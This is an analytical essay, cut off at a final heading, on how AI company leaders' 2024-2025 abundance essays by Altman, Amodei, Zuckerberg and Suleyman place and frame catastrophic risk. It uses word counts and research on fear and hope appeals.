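# AI company leaders' essays on abundance, 2024 to 2025, and how they communicate catastrophic risk

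## The essays, their authors and the ideas needed to read them

An abundance essay is a public text in which the head of an AI company describes the large benefits that advanced AI could bring. The heads of several leading AI companies published such essays in 2024 and 2025. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote three of the best known. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote the longest. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, each published one in 2025. The benefits they describe include cures for most diseases, cheap clean energy and a personal AI helper for everyone.

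The four authors also build and sell the technology. In 2023, three of them signed a warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers. They included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Suleyman, who then headed Inflection AI. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its staff verified the signatures by email or through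 personal contact.

Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statement. The centre's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, listed executives from Microsoft and Google as signers, "but notably not Meta". IT Brew pointed out in *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI research lead, had not signed either, although Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, had. Any charge of inconsistency with the statement therefore applies to Altman, Amodei and Suleyman, who signed it, but not to Zuckerberg for his optimism in 2025.

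The signers also committed themselves to less than the word "extinction" might suggest. None of them promised to slow down, spend a given sum on safety or support a particular law. Altman had criticised an earlier open letter, which asked for a pause in AI development, for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune, in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), remarked that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance but does drop the pause. The centre wanted the statement to make it easier to talk about the worst risks and to show how many experts took them seriously.

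Altman published the first of his three essays about sixteen months later, and Amodei followed within weeks. A person can consistently believe in both the danger and the abundance, since a technology powerful enough to end most disease may also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. It is less clear why someone who takes extinction seriously would fill the limited space of a public essay with abundance, and what readers will then believe about the danger.

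### Six essays and two forerunners

Altman published his essays on his personal website. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, keeps improving as companies put more resources into it. *Three Observations* followed in February 2025 and *The Gentle Singularity* in June. Altman (2025) also posted related pieces there, including a new year's reflection on OpenAI and a September post about building AI infrastructure. Amodei also used his own website. Zuckerberg signed Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on a company page, with only his first name. Suleyman (2025) ended *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* by inviting readers to apply for jobs on his team.

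| Date | Essay | Author and company | Words | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* | Altman, OpenAI | 1,132 | Superintelligence may be a few thousand days away, and cheap computing can spread its benefits widely. |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei, Anthropic | 14,700 | If all goes right, AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. |
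| 9 February 2025 | *Three Observations* | Altman, OpenAI | about 1,230 | AI improves predictably with spending, gets cheaper fast and repays ever larger investment. |
| 10 June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman, OpenAI | about 1,740 | The takeoff has begun, and people will experience it as gradual and manageable. |
| 30 July 2025 | *Personal Superintelligence* | Zuckerberg, Meta | 622 | Everyone should have a superintelligence that serves their own goals. |
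| 6 November 2025 | *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* | Suleyman, Microsoft | about 2,900 | Companies should build very advanced AI that stays limited, controllable and in people's service. |

The exact word counts come from Axios' *Shield your eyes*, a guide to the genre. Amodei wrote about two thirds of the words in the table, so a general claim about "the essays" can be true of five of the six and still not describe most of the text.

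*Three Observations* sets out the economics that the other essays take for granted. Altman first claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence then requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, so steady progress needs exponentially growing budgets. His second claim is that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and he cites a drop of about 150 times in the price per token (a word or piece of a word) between early 2023 and mid-2024. His third is that the social and economic value of equal steps in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". This conclusion depends on the third claim, because costs would otherwise eventually overtake returns. Altman supports the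 first claim with scaling laws, the measured regularities between a model's size, data and performance, and the second with figures, but he gives no evidence for the third.

This economics also includes a warning of sorts about scarcity, and the remedy is to build more infrastructure. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon, defends AI* quoted Altman's view from 2024 that too little infrastructure would leave AI "a very limited resource that wars get fought over".

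Two older texts laid the groundwork for these essays. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman predicted that AI would make goods cheap and labour less valuable, and he proposed taxing companies and land so that every adult American would own a share of the gains. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people had held it back, and he listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign".

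### Powerful AI, superintelligence, alignment and catastrophe

Many people in the industry speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they usually mean AI that matches humans at most mental tasks. Altman himself calls it "a weakly defined term" in *Three Observations*, and he attached a footnote to assure readers that his use of it did not alter OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. Amodei dislikes the term, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. He writes of "powerful AI" instead and gives it six properties:

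1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch.
2. It has all the channels that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
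4. It has no body of its own, but it can control robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or join forces, as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarizes the AI he has in mind as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though possibly much later. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after its arrival, so anyone checking them has to count from then rather than from the date of publication.

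Amodei does not expect powerful AI to transform the world overnight. Borrowing from economics, he asks how much extra intelligence adds when other things are scarce. An air force with plenty of pilots and few planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a brilliant AI still has to wait for cells to grow and clinical trials to run. It may lack data, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Laws and human habits slow it further, and physics sets limits that intelligence cannot remove. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles in time, so he predicts a transformation over years rather than days. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the dangers, repeats the definition of powerful AI word for word, so the risks it describes come from the same kind of system that he hopes will cure diseases.

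Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Suleyman makes the usual distinction that AGI matches human performance at all tasks, while superintelligence goes far beyond it. What Amodei calls powerful AI already overlaps with superintelligence. But the authors do not all mean the same kind of system. Zuckerberg never defines the word in his text for Meta, but he describes a helper that knows its user deeply and uses devices such as glasses to see and hear what the user does. Suleyman prefers a series of systems that each excel in one domain, such as medicine, because he thinks people could control them more easily.

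Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Altman asks for a robust guarantee that AI systems will act on "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He gives social media feeds as an example of misalignment, because their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling, which serves their short-term preferences but overrides their long-term ones. Suleyman distinguishes alignment, which means making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them, from containment, which means securing and controlling it from outside. He adds that a system that keeps improving itself would need both continually.

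Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or a comparable disaster. Extinction is the extreme case. A badly aligned system could cause such a disaster, and so could people who use an obedient one as a weapon. The definition excludes present harms, meaning damage that AI systems and their production already do, for example to workers, to people wrongly judged by software or to the environment. It also excludes job losses, which are serious and which Altman acknowledges more than once, so an essay can discuss unemployment frankly without addressing catastrophic risk.

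### How people respond to warnings and promises

In research on risk communication, a fear appeal is a message that tries to move people by describing a harm. A heating engineer makes one when she tells a homeowner that an old boiler could leak carbon monoxide and kill the family in their sleep. How the owner reacts depends a good deal on efficacy, which is the belief that a response to the threat works and that one can carry it out. If the engineer adds that a cheap alarm sounds in time and that anyone can fit one, the owner has something to do. An owner who hears only about the danger may prefer not to think about it.

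She might also say that a new boiler would bring warm rooms and lower bills if the owner orders it before winter. This is a hope appeal, which shows people a good outcome they can help bring about. The condition matters because people have no reason to act if the good outcome will happen whatever they do.

Framing is the choice of which side of a matter to show. An engineer can say that a new boiler saves a certain sum each year or that the old one wastes it, and people may react differently even though the sum is the same. Opportunity framing presents AI policy mainly as a way to capture benefits rather than prevent harm. In a written text, much of the framing comes from risk placement: where a risk appears, how much space it gets, and what comes directly before and after it.

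Source credibility is how expert and honest an audience takes a speaker to be. The engineer knows boilers, but she also sells them, so she has a vested interest, meaning that she gains if the owner believes her. The heads of AI companies are in a similar position. But while the engineer's warning and promise both help her sell a boiler, a warning of extinction may lead to tighter regulation of an AI company, even if it also advertises how powerful the product is.

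### Five readings of the essays

Before turning to the benefits of AI, Amodei explained why he had said so little about them. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas human choices could change the risks a great deal. He also thought companies that praise their own technology can look like propagandists or seem to be distracting people from its downsides. He was wary of company leaders who talk like prophets, and of a science-fiction tone that puts most people off. He still wrote the essay because he considered fear an insufficient motive.

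Some readers see the essays as necessary hope, because they think people will not make the effort to get through a dangerous period unless they can see something worth reaching. Others find the essays falsely reassuring, calmer than the authors' own beliefs justify. *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (Axios, 2024) came close to this view when it faulted Altman for not even trying to counter fears about AI. A third group sees the essays as marketing, since an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars "may have no choice but to promise paradise", as Axios put it. Critics concerned with present harms see a distraction, because talk of future paradise or extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting today. Still others read the essays as a claim to authority, in which the men who describe the future also present themselves as the ones who should build it and decide its terms.

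## Where each essay puts catastrophic risk

These readings disagree partly about what the essays contain, which anyone can check in the texts. All six essays mention danger, but none uses the word "catastrophe" or "extinction", although three of the four authors signed a statement in 2023 that used the word "extinction". The essays refer to "risks", "challenges", "safety issues" and "downsides". OpenAI had used stronger language in February 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the company capped its shareholders' returns so that it would have no incentive to risk "deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

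To compare the essays fairly, one needs a rule for what counts as a passage about risk. The shares in the table include every word of a sentence in which the author does one of these things:

- mentions AI safety, misalignment, or AI as a cause of war or tyranny
- speaks of AI's risks without naming them
- proposes an answer to any of these dangers

Sentences that deal only with jobs, incomes or access to the technology do not count, because those harms fall outside catastrophic risk.

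| | *Machines of Loving Grace* | *The Intelligence Age* | *The Gentle Singularity* | *Personal Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Amodei | Altman | Altman | Zuckerberg |
| Where danger first appears | First sentence | Two thirds of the way through | Fifth paragraph | Nearly four fifths of the way through |
| Share of the text | About 5% | 7% | 9% | 4% |
| Dangers named | AI in the hands of dictators; unaligned AI, in one parenthesis | War over scarce computing power; otherwise only "risks" | Misalignment | "Novel safety concerns" |
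| Who is to act | Democracies and AI companies; in the end, everyone | "We" | "We", and later society | Meta |
| Remedy | Keep democracies ahead and share the benefits with countries that join them | Build more chips and power supply; "figure out" the rest | Solve alignment, then spread superintelligence cheaply | Rigour, and care about what to release openly |
| What comes next | After the opening: a world where "everything goes right" | After the high stakes: a future "so bright" that no one can do it justice | After the plan: the industry is "building a brain for the world" | "Still", people need as much power as possible |

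The shares are within five percentage points of one another. Amodei's is almost the same as Zuckerberg's, although few readers would call their essays alike. The authors differ more in which dangers they name and in what they write after naming them.

### Amodei's best-case assumption

Amodei begins, "I think and talk a lot about the risks of powerful AI." He discusses the risks for 118 words and calls them the only thing standing between people and "a fundamentally positive future". In the next paragraph, he says the essay is about what a world with powerful AI might look like "if everything goes right".

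That condition excludes most of what people in the field mean by catastrophic risk. Amodei mentions unaligned AI once, in his list of things that will slow progress. He writes that many things cannot be done without breaking laws or harming people, and that an aligned AI would not want to do them. He adds in parentheses that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks", then returns to the list.

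Amodei's biology chapter contains a similar omission. He predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all "natural" infectious disease. The word "natural" excludes pathogens that people might engineer, and he does not discuss them, although the knowledge that helps a researcher design a vaccine can also help someone design a weapon.

Amodei labels his scenario as the best case at the start of the essay and again at the end, where he admits he does not know whether such a world is realistic. Readers can easily lose sight of that label because he writes much of what lies between as a forecast. He calls the compression of a century of biology into a few years "my basic prediction" and says he makes his predictions "earnestly and sincerely". Someone who opened the essay at the biology chapter would find long arguments about clinical trials and laboratory delays, but no reminder that the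 forecast also depends on somebody having solved alignment.

Amodei does not extend this assumption to politics. In his fourth chapter, on peace and governance, he points out that humans would still threaten each other even if disease, poverty and inequality had all receded. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy as he thinks it favours health. It can help either side in a conflict, and it seems likely to improve the propaganda and surveillance that dictators need. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". The other three main essays contain no estimate this bleak about anything important.

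### The entente strategy

Amodei's answer to this danger is what he calls an "entente strategy", and he sets it out in some detail:

1. A coalition of democracies seeks a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It secures its supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
2. The coalition uses AI to gain firm military superiority. This is the stick.
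3. It also offers the benefits of powerful AI to a growing circle of countries, which in return support its efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
4. As more of the world joins, the worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain than by facing a stronger opponent.

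If the whole strategy works, it could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which the advantage democracies had when the Soviet Union fell would last. Amodei thinks this would be very difficult because it would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer incentives and when to apply pressure.

He is somewhat more hopeful about the struggle inside each country. Democracies with the best AI could counter hostile propaganda and supply information that autocracies cannot block. He imagines dissidents carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Milošević government in Serbia. He says victory is not assured here either.

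Amodei credits the strategy's name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation that advises on policy and defence. The physicist Max Tegmark described the strategy as gaining traction among people in national security, AI safety and the technology industry.

The coalition's first step is to scale quickly, which helps against a rival government but may leave less time to make sure that the coalition's own systems are aligned. Amodei does not weigh the danger from rivals against the danger of misalignment. He has no need to, because he assumes at the outset that everything goes right, and in that case the democracies' AI does what they intend. This assumption may be harmless in a chapter on curing Alzheimer's disease, but it matters more in a chapter that recommends a policy to governments, which would have to carry out the policy without knowing whether the assumption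 holds.

### Scarce computing power and jobs

*The Intelligence Age* first mentions a danger about two thirds of the way through, where Sam Altman warns that a shortage of computing power could lead to wars and leave AI mostly to the rich. Earlier in the essay, he says that it is a mistake "to get distracted by any particular challenge" and that "we will solve the remaining problems". He does not list the problems, so readers cannot tell whether alignment is one of them.

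Altman's most direct admission of risk comes right after the sentence on war. He writes that the Intelligence Age brings "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" and "will not be an entirely positive story". The two sentences total 52 words and name no specific danger. Readers who knew about the extinction statement could take them as a reference to it, but others might think of unemployment or fake videos.

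In the second of those sentences, Altman also says people owe it to themselves and the future to deal with the risks because the upside is "so tremendous." Amodei reasons similarly when he describes risks as what stands between humanity and a good future. In both essays, danger is mainly an obstacle to the benefits. Amodei concludes that he should keep talking mostly about risks, while Altman's next paragraph begins with his belief in a future "so bright" that nobody writing today could describe it adequately.

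Altman returns to the harms two paragraphs later and introduces them as the kind of downsides that people have seen with other technologies. His one example is labour markets, and job loss is the only harm he describes at any length. He gives labour markets 58 words, more than he gave to the high stakes, and uses some of them to reassure readers that most jobs will change slowly and that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". The essay ends by saying that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable.

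The warning about scarcity is more concrete than the one about high stakes, and journalists could report it more easily. *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, published by the German technology site Heise, reported Altman's warning that wars could break out if AI remained a limited resource, and that it might become a tool for rich people. People who read no further would have learned that the danger lies in having too little AI. Altman returned to the idea in *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 post, where he wrote that limited computing power might force people to choose between curing cancer and giving every student a tutor. He concluded "let's go build", since nobody wants to make that choice.

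### Altman's two-step plan

By June 2025 Altman was using the word "misalignment". In the fifth paragraph of *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that because hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT, a small new capability can do a great deal of good and a small misalignment "can cause a great deal of negative impact". The clause on misalignment is 18 words long, and the next paragraph moves on to AI agents that can do real cognitive work.

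The risk in that clause comes from scale. Slightly bad advice from a chatbot does little to one person, but the same flaw repeated across a huge number of users adds up to serious harm. This problem is real, and readers can grasp it at once. The extinction statement is about a different fear, that a very capable system, or someone using it, does something people can neither stop nor undo. That could happen with a system that has only a few users.

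About three quarters of the way through, Altman returns to the subject. He acknowledges "serious challenges" and says that "we do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally". He then offers a plan, which he introduces cautiously as something the best path "might be" like:

1. Solve the alignment problem well enough to give a robust guarantee.
2. Then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

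The most important thing about this plan is that Altman puts alignment before distribution. He also asks for a guarantee, which is a high standard. His emphasis was different five months earlier, when he wrote in his new year's reflection that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, so that society can adapt and the company can learn from experience. The two positions are compatible if gradual release applies to today's weaker systems and the guarantee applies to superintelligence. But he does not draw that line, and OpenAI could cite either position to justify launching a product.

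Altman uses 28 of the first step's 71 words to explain what it means to solve alignment and the other 43 for his example of misalignment, social media feeds. The example illustrates well how a system can pursue its target very successfully and still fail the people it serves, because someone chose the wrong target. But the company that runs a feed can change it or switch it off at any time, while the worry with a misaligned superintelligence is that nobody could. Like his other illustration of misalignment, this one leaves out the loss of control that makes the problem potentially catastrophic.

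His second step is longer, at 109 words. Altman expects "plenty of mistakes" and says that "some things will go really wrong", but he trusts society to learn and adapt quickly. People can learn only from mistakes they survive and can still correct, so the plan makes sense only if the first step has already ruled out all others. Altman offers no method for the first step and no test of when it is complete. He also does not say what companies should do if they learn to build superintelligence before they learn to align it, when the order of the steps would matter most.

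Altman also leaves unclear who should carry out the plan. He writes that "we" must get AI systems to pursue what "we collectively really want", using the same pronoun for the few thousand employees of a few companies who train the systems and for the people whose wishes are supposed to count, which is everyone. He does ask the world to start a conversation soon about the "broad bounds" on what users may do and about how to define collective alignment, but he names no institution that could hold it. In the paragraph after the plan, he finally defines "we" as the whole industry, not just OpenAI, and says the industry is building a brain for the world.

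By the table's rule, this essay's passages on risk total 151 words, or 9%. The count excludes the second step because it is mostly about access. Someone who thinks that spreading superintelligence widely itself protects against tyranny could reasonably include the whole plan, which would raise the share to about 15%.

Altman ends his essay with a wish: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." The word "uneventfully" suggests that he can imagine the transition going badly. Readers who already worry about AI may notice this implication, but the line would not alert anyone else.

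### A word count of Zuckerberg's letter

The first 482 words of Zuckerberg's letter for Meta contain nothing on safety. The body has 616 words, or 622 with the title, signature and date, which is the count Axios reported. Zuckerberg then writes that "superintelligence will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta will need to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and careful about what it releases as open source. These two sentences total 26 words, or 4.2% of the body, compared with 32 words for his one sentence on smart glasses.

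After mentioning novel safety concerns, Zuckerberg writes, "Still, we believe that building a free society requires" giving people as much power as possible. Safety and empowerment thus appear as opposing considerations, and the passage ends with empowerment. He does not say which concerns are novel, how serious they might be or who besides Meta should deal with them.

One paragraph later he does give a warning. The rest of the decade will probably decide whether superintelligence gives individuals more power or becomes "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". Whether this belongs in the count depends on what he means by replacing. An earlier sentence helps, in which he says that others in the industry want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". Read together, the two sentences are about people losing their work and their independence.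 They are not about people losing their lives. The share changes considerably with the decision:

| What the count includes | Words | Share of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| The two safety sentences | 26 | 4.2% |
| These and the ten-word clause on replacing society | 36 | 5.8% |
| These and the whole sentence that contains the clause | 66 | 10.7% |
| All of that and the sentence on the rivals' plans | 97 | 15.7% |

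The 4% figure is better for catastrophic risk as defined here, because Zuckerberg's warning is most naturally read as being about work. However, "society" is broader than "jobs", and a reader could take it to mean that humans lose their place in the world altogether. About 11% is a fairer figure for danger of any kind, so the 4% figure doesn't show that he warned of nothing else.

In both of the sentences that the higher counts add, the danger comes from what somebody wants AI to do. Meta's rivals intend to automate all work, and the "force" in the closing warning is "focused on" replacing people. A reader who accepts this will see the choice between Meta's aims and those of other companies as the main safeguard. If the essay addresses the alignment problem, which is the possibility that a system might not do what its makers intend, it does so only implicitly, in the two sentences about safety.

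### Altman's trade-off and Suleyman's open question

In *Three Observations*, Altman treats safety as one side of a trade-off. He accepts "a balance between safety and individual empowerment" and concedes that some decisions on AGI safety will be unpopular, but says OpenAI should lean further towards empowerment as AGI approaches. The other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI to control their people through mass surveillance. He covers these points in two sentences, which make up about 105 of the essay's roughly 1,230 words, or 9%.

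Altman shares the fear Amodei raises in his chapter on governance, but proposes nearly the opposite remedy. Amodei wants a group of governments to hold the lead in AI and share its benefits on conditions, while Altman wants individuals to have more control over the technology and expects OpenAI to release more of it openly. Neither remedy deals with a system that escapes everyone's control. Altman also presents empowerment and surveillance as the two likely paths, which leaves out the possibility that the AI itself goes wrong.

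Of the four authors, only Suleyman gives the problem of control its own heading, "Containment is necessary". The passage is about 257 words, or 9% of his essay, and he returns to the subject several times. He asks how people could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He reports that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met "has a reassuring answer to this question", and he invites anyone who finds this overdramatic to send a rebuttal.

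Zuckerberg, Altman and Suleyman all describe AI self-improvement, but a count of risk passages would include only Suleyman's account. Zuckerberg opens his letter by saying that Meta's systems have begun to improve themselves, which he presents as a sign that superintelligence is "in sight". Altman describes the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and goes on to discuss the speed of progress. Suleyman argues in his passage on containment that, because of self-improvement, aligning a system once would not be enough. Even leaving criminals aside, every laboratory, start-up and government would have to keep doing it "in perpetuity".

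Suleyman is less consistent about how much risk his own remedy would remove. He makes the modest and plausible claim that his single-domain systems pose "less severe" problems of alignment and containment. Elsewhere he promises all the goodness of science without the "uncontrollable risks", and an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box". Near the end he hopes only to avoid "some of the risks". He also concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, so Microsoft's restraint would not protect anyone unless companies and governments coordinated. He calls for such coordination but does not say what form it should take.

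He puts the good news before the bad, reversing the usual order. After his pages on AI companions, medicine and clean energy, he suggests that the next decade may be the most productive in history. His next sentence is "And yet, the risks are growing faster than ever before."

### Limits of the word counts

*The Intelligence Age* devotes a larger share of its words to risk than *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Axios rated it as more utopian. On a "utopia meter" from 1 to 5, Axios gave Altman's essay a 5, Zuckerberg's a 4 and Amodei's a 3. The ratings are one journalist's half-joking judgement, but the mismatch is easy to explain. Amodei keeps qualifying his promises, which makes his essay less rosy even though these qualifications don't count as passages about risk. He calls 20% annual growth in poor countries "a dream scenario", doubts that AI could run an economy and says that much of his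 chapter on governance may be "unrealistically utopian".

Percentages also don't show how much a reader learns. Amodei's opening paragraph and the core of his governance chapter make up 5% of his essay, but at about 634 words they are longer than Zuckerberg's whole letter. Altman's 52 words on high stakes count the same as 52 words describing a particular disaster would. Zuckerberg's letter would score zero under a stricter rule that counted only sentences naming mass death or the loss of human control over AI. Nobody has established what share would be right, and an essay about the benefits of AI will naturally spend most of its words on them.

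In 2024, Amodei told readers that he would probably keep talking mostly about risks, and in January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a sequel that he wrote to jar people, provoke a public debate and detail the risks. Any assessment of his communication as a whole has to include both essays. But people who read only the first did not get that detail, and those who read it when it came out had to wait fifteen months for the second.

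## The case that warnings need hope beside them

Amodei and Altman both tried to change how people feel about AI. Amodei wanted to give people who worry about the risks something to work towards. Altman told them living through the change would be easier than it looks from a distance. Only Amodei explains why warnings alone might fail.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei begins with his own reputation. He and Anthropic talk about risks so often that people take him for a "doomer", which he says he is not. His argument for writing about benefits runs roughly like this:

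1. Since only the risks stand in the way of a good future, anyone who works on them is already working for that future.
2. Many of AI's effects are "adversarial or dangerous", so people who have reasons to quarrel will have to face them together.
3. Fear motivates people, but not enough. A plan that consists only of fighting fires gives them no common aim.
4. They need an outcome that leaves everyone better off, "something to rally people to rise above their squabbles".
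5. The outcome has to be concrete. Amodei expects many of his details to be wrong, but he thinks a specific picture advances discussion more than a hedged and abstract one.

He gives no evidence for the third step, a claim about psychology that researchers can test, but he defends the fourth near the end of the essay. He argues that nearly everyone would agree that children shouldn't die of a disease medicine can prevent, and that it is a short step from there to believing everyone's children deserve the same protection. He thinks that many small intuitions like this, about fairness, cooperation and autonomy, add up to the rule of law and democracy, and that they unite people in a way destructive impulses do not.

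This works well for the chapters on health, since almost everyone wants diseases like Alzheimer's cured. It works less well for the chapter on governance, where the coalition's rivals would have to stop competing before they received all the benefits. Amodei concedes that some readers may not want the world he describes.

### His four reasons for having said little

Amodei follows some of his four reasons for avoiding such an essay more closely than others. The first is leverage, by which he means that effort does more good on the risks than on benefits the market will deliver anyway. The chapters on biology and neuroscience fit this reason poorly, because they mostly describe what he expects research to deliver once powerful AI exists. The chapter on poverty fits better, because there he says people must work to bring about rapid growth in poor countries, which is "not what happens by default".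 He could also reply that hope provides leverage if it makes people work harder on the risks, but that reply depends on the untested third step.

Amodei's second reason is that he could look like a propagandist, and he adds that spending too much time "talking your book", a finance phrase for promoting what one already owns, is bad for the soul. The essay is fairly restrained. It never mentions Claude and hardly mentions Anthropic's work, and Amodei says where he is less confident, for instance when he moves from medicine to economics. Anthropic still gains if readers come to believe in powerful AI.

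Third, Amodei objects to leaders who talk like prophets and to religious language about practical goals. He doesn't present himself as a prophet. He calls himself an informed amateur on economic development, suggests that a group of experts should write a better version of the essay, and gives himself and his readers only "some small role" in what follows. But his tone is still religious in places. His title, which includes the word "grace", comes from a Richard Brautigan poem, he expects many people to be "literally moved to tears", and he calls the destination "a thing of transcendent beauty".

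Amodei's last reason for usually saying little about AI's benefits is that the tone of science fiction puts people off. He therefore says little about mind uploading, which means copying a person's brain into software, and places it beyond the period he is discussing. In a footnote he defends being "tame". But he also suggests that a future economy might run on Whuffie points, a reputation currency from a Cory Doctorow novel, and he builds his closing argument on *The Player of Games*, a novel by Iain M. Banks. In another footnote he admits that this breaks his own rule, and explains that science fiction is one of the few sources of expansive thought experiments about the future.

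### Altman's argument that people will adapt

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argues instead that people quickly get used to each advance. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, so that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He cites history as support, saying that people found new things to do after the industrial revolution and that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs are games. He concludes that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything" and that living through the singularity will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

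He supports this with a remark about exponential growth, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The mathematics is sound. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every year, the gain over the next twelve months will equal the whole level reached so far, and the gain over the past twelve months was half of that level. These proportions are the same at every point on the curve, so no single year stands out as the one in which everything changed.

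That holds only while the doubling time stays the same, and Altman gives reasons why it might shrink. If AI can do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, or if robots can build more robots, he writes that the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". If the doubling time fell from a year to a month, the curve could still be smooth, but people would have a twelfth of the time to get used to each doubling. Amodei is more cautious, writing that "there's only so much change people can handle at once" and that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

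Altman was less calm in conversation. In July, Fortune (2025) reported on his interview with the podcaster Theo Von, who asked whether AI development should slow down. Altman compared the competition among AI companies to a race and acknowledged that the future feels uncertain even to the people building the systems. He then said history suggests that people find a way to put themselves "at the center of the story".

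### What a hope appeal has to contain

An argument like Altman's can calm a reader, but it doesn't give the reader anything to do. In the earlier example of the heating engineer, it is as if she told the owner that people always get used to a new boiler. Researchers who study persuasion ask more of a hopeful message. Worthington, in *Hope Appeals*, a textbook chapter, sets out a theory by the communication researcher A. E. Chadwick that divides such a message into two parts:

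- **An opportunity.** Readers must find the outcome important, in line with their own goals, possible, and likely to make the future better.
- **An action.** The message recommends something specific that readers expect to work and feel able to do.

Worthington's example is a message asking people in Utqiaġvik, Alaska, to turn off their porch lights so that everyone can see the night sky. A reader who thinks porch lights make no difference will not feel hope, even if he loves the stars. The theory is fairly new, and Worthington says it needs more research. But the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* gives similar advice under the heading "Combine Hope with Actions".

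Amodei's essay easily meets the first requirement. Most people want less disease and poverty, and he argues at length that AI could bring this about. On the second, he asks everyone to "do their part" but doesn't tell most readers what their part is. He is more specific with a few groups, advising neuroscientists to borrow a particular idea from AI research and giving democratic governments the entente strategy. An official could read the governance chapter as a full hope appeal, but a nurse who wanted to help after reading the essay would have to work out alone what to do.

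Altman also describes an attractive future, and he calls very cheap intelligence "well within grasp". He comes closest to recommending an action when he wishes the world would soon start a conversation about the limits society should set. But his reasons for confidence do not depend on that conversation. If people adapt to almost anything, they will adapt whether or not a given reader acts. SiliconANGLE (2024) joked about this aspect of *The Intelligence Age*, telling readers that if Altman had the timing right, they should probably start planning to "put your feet up".

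By this standard, *The Gentle Singularity* is a reassurance, and *Machines of Loving Grace* is a hope appeal to a small audience and an inspiring picture for everyone else. Reassurance can be useful, since a frightened person may refuse to think about a subject. But reassuring people is different from giving them the motive that Amodei thought fear could not supply.

### Sympathetic readers

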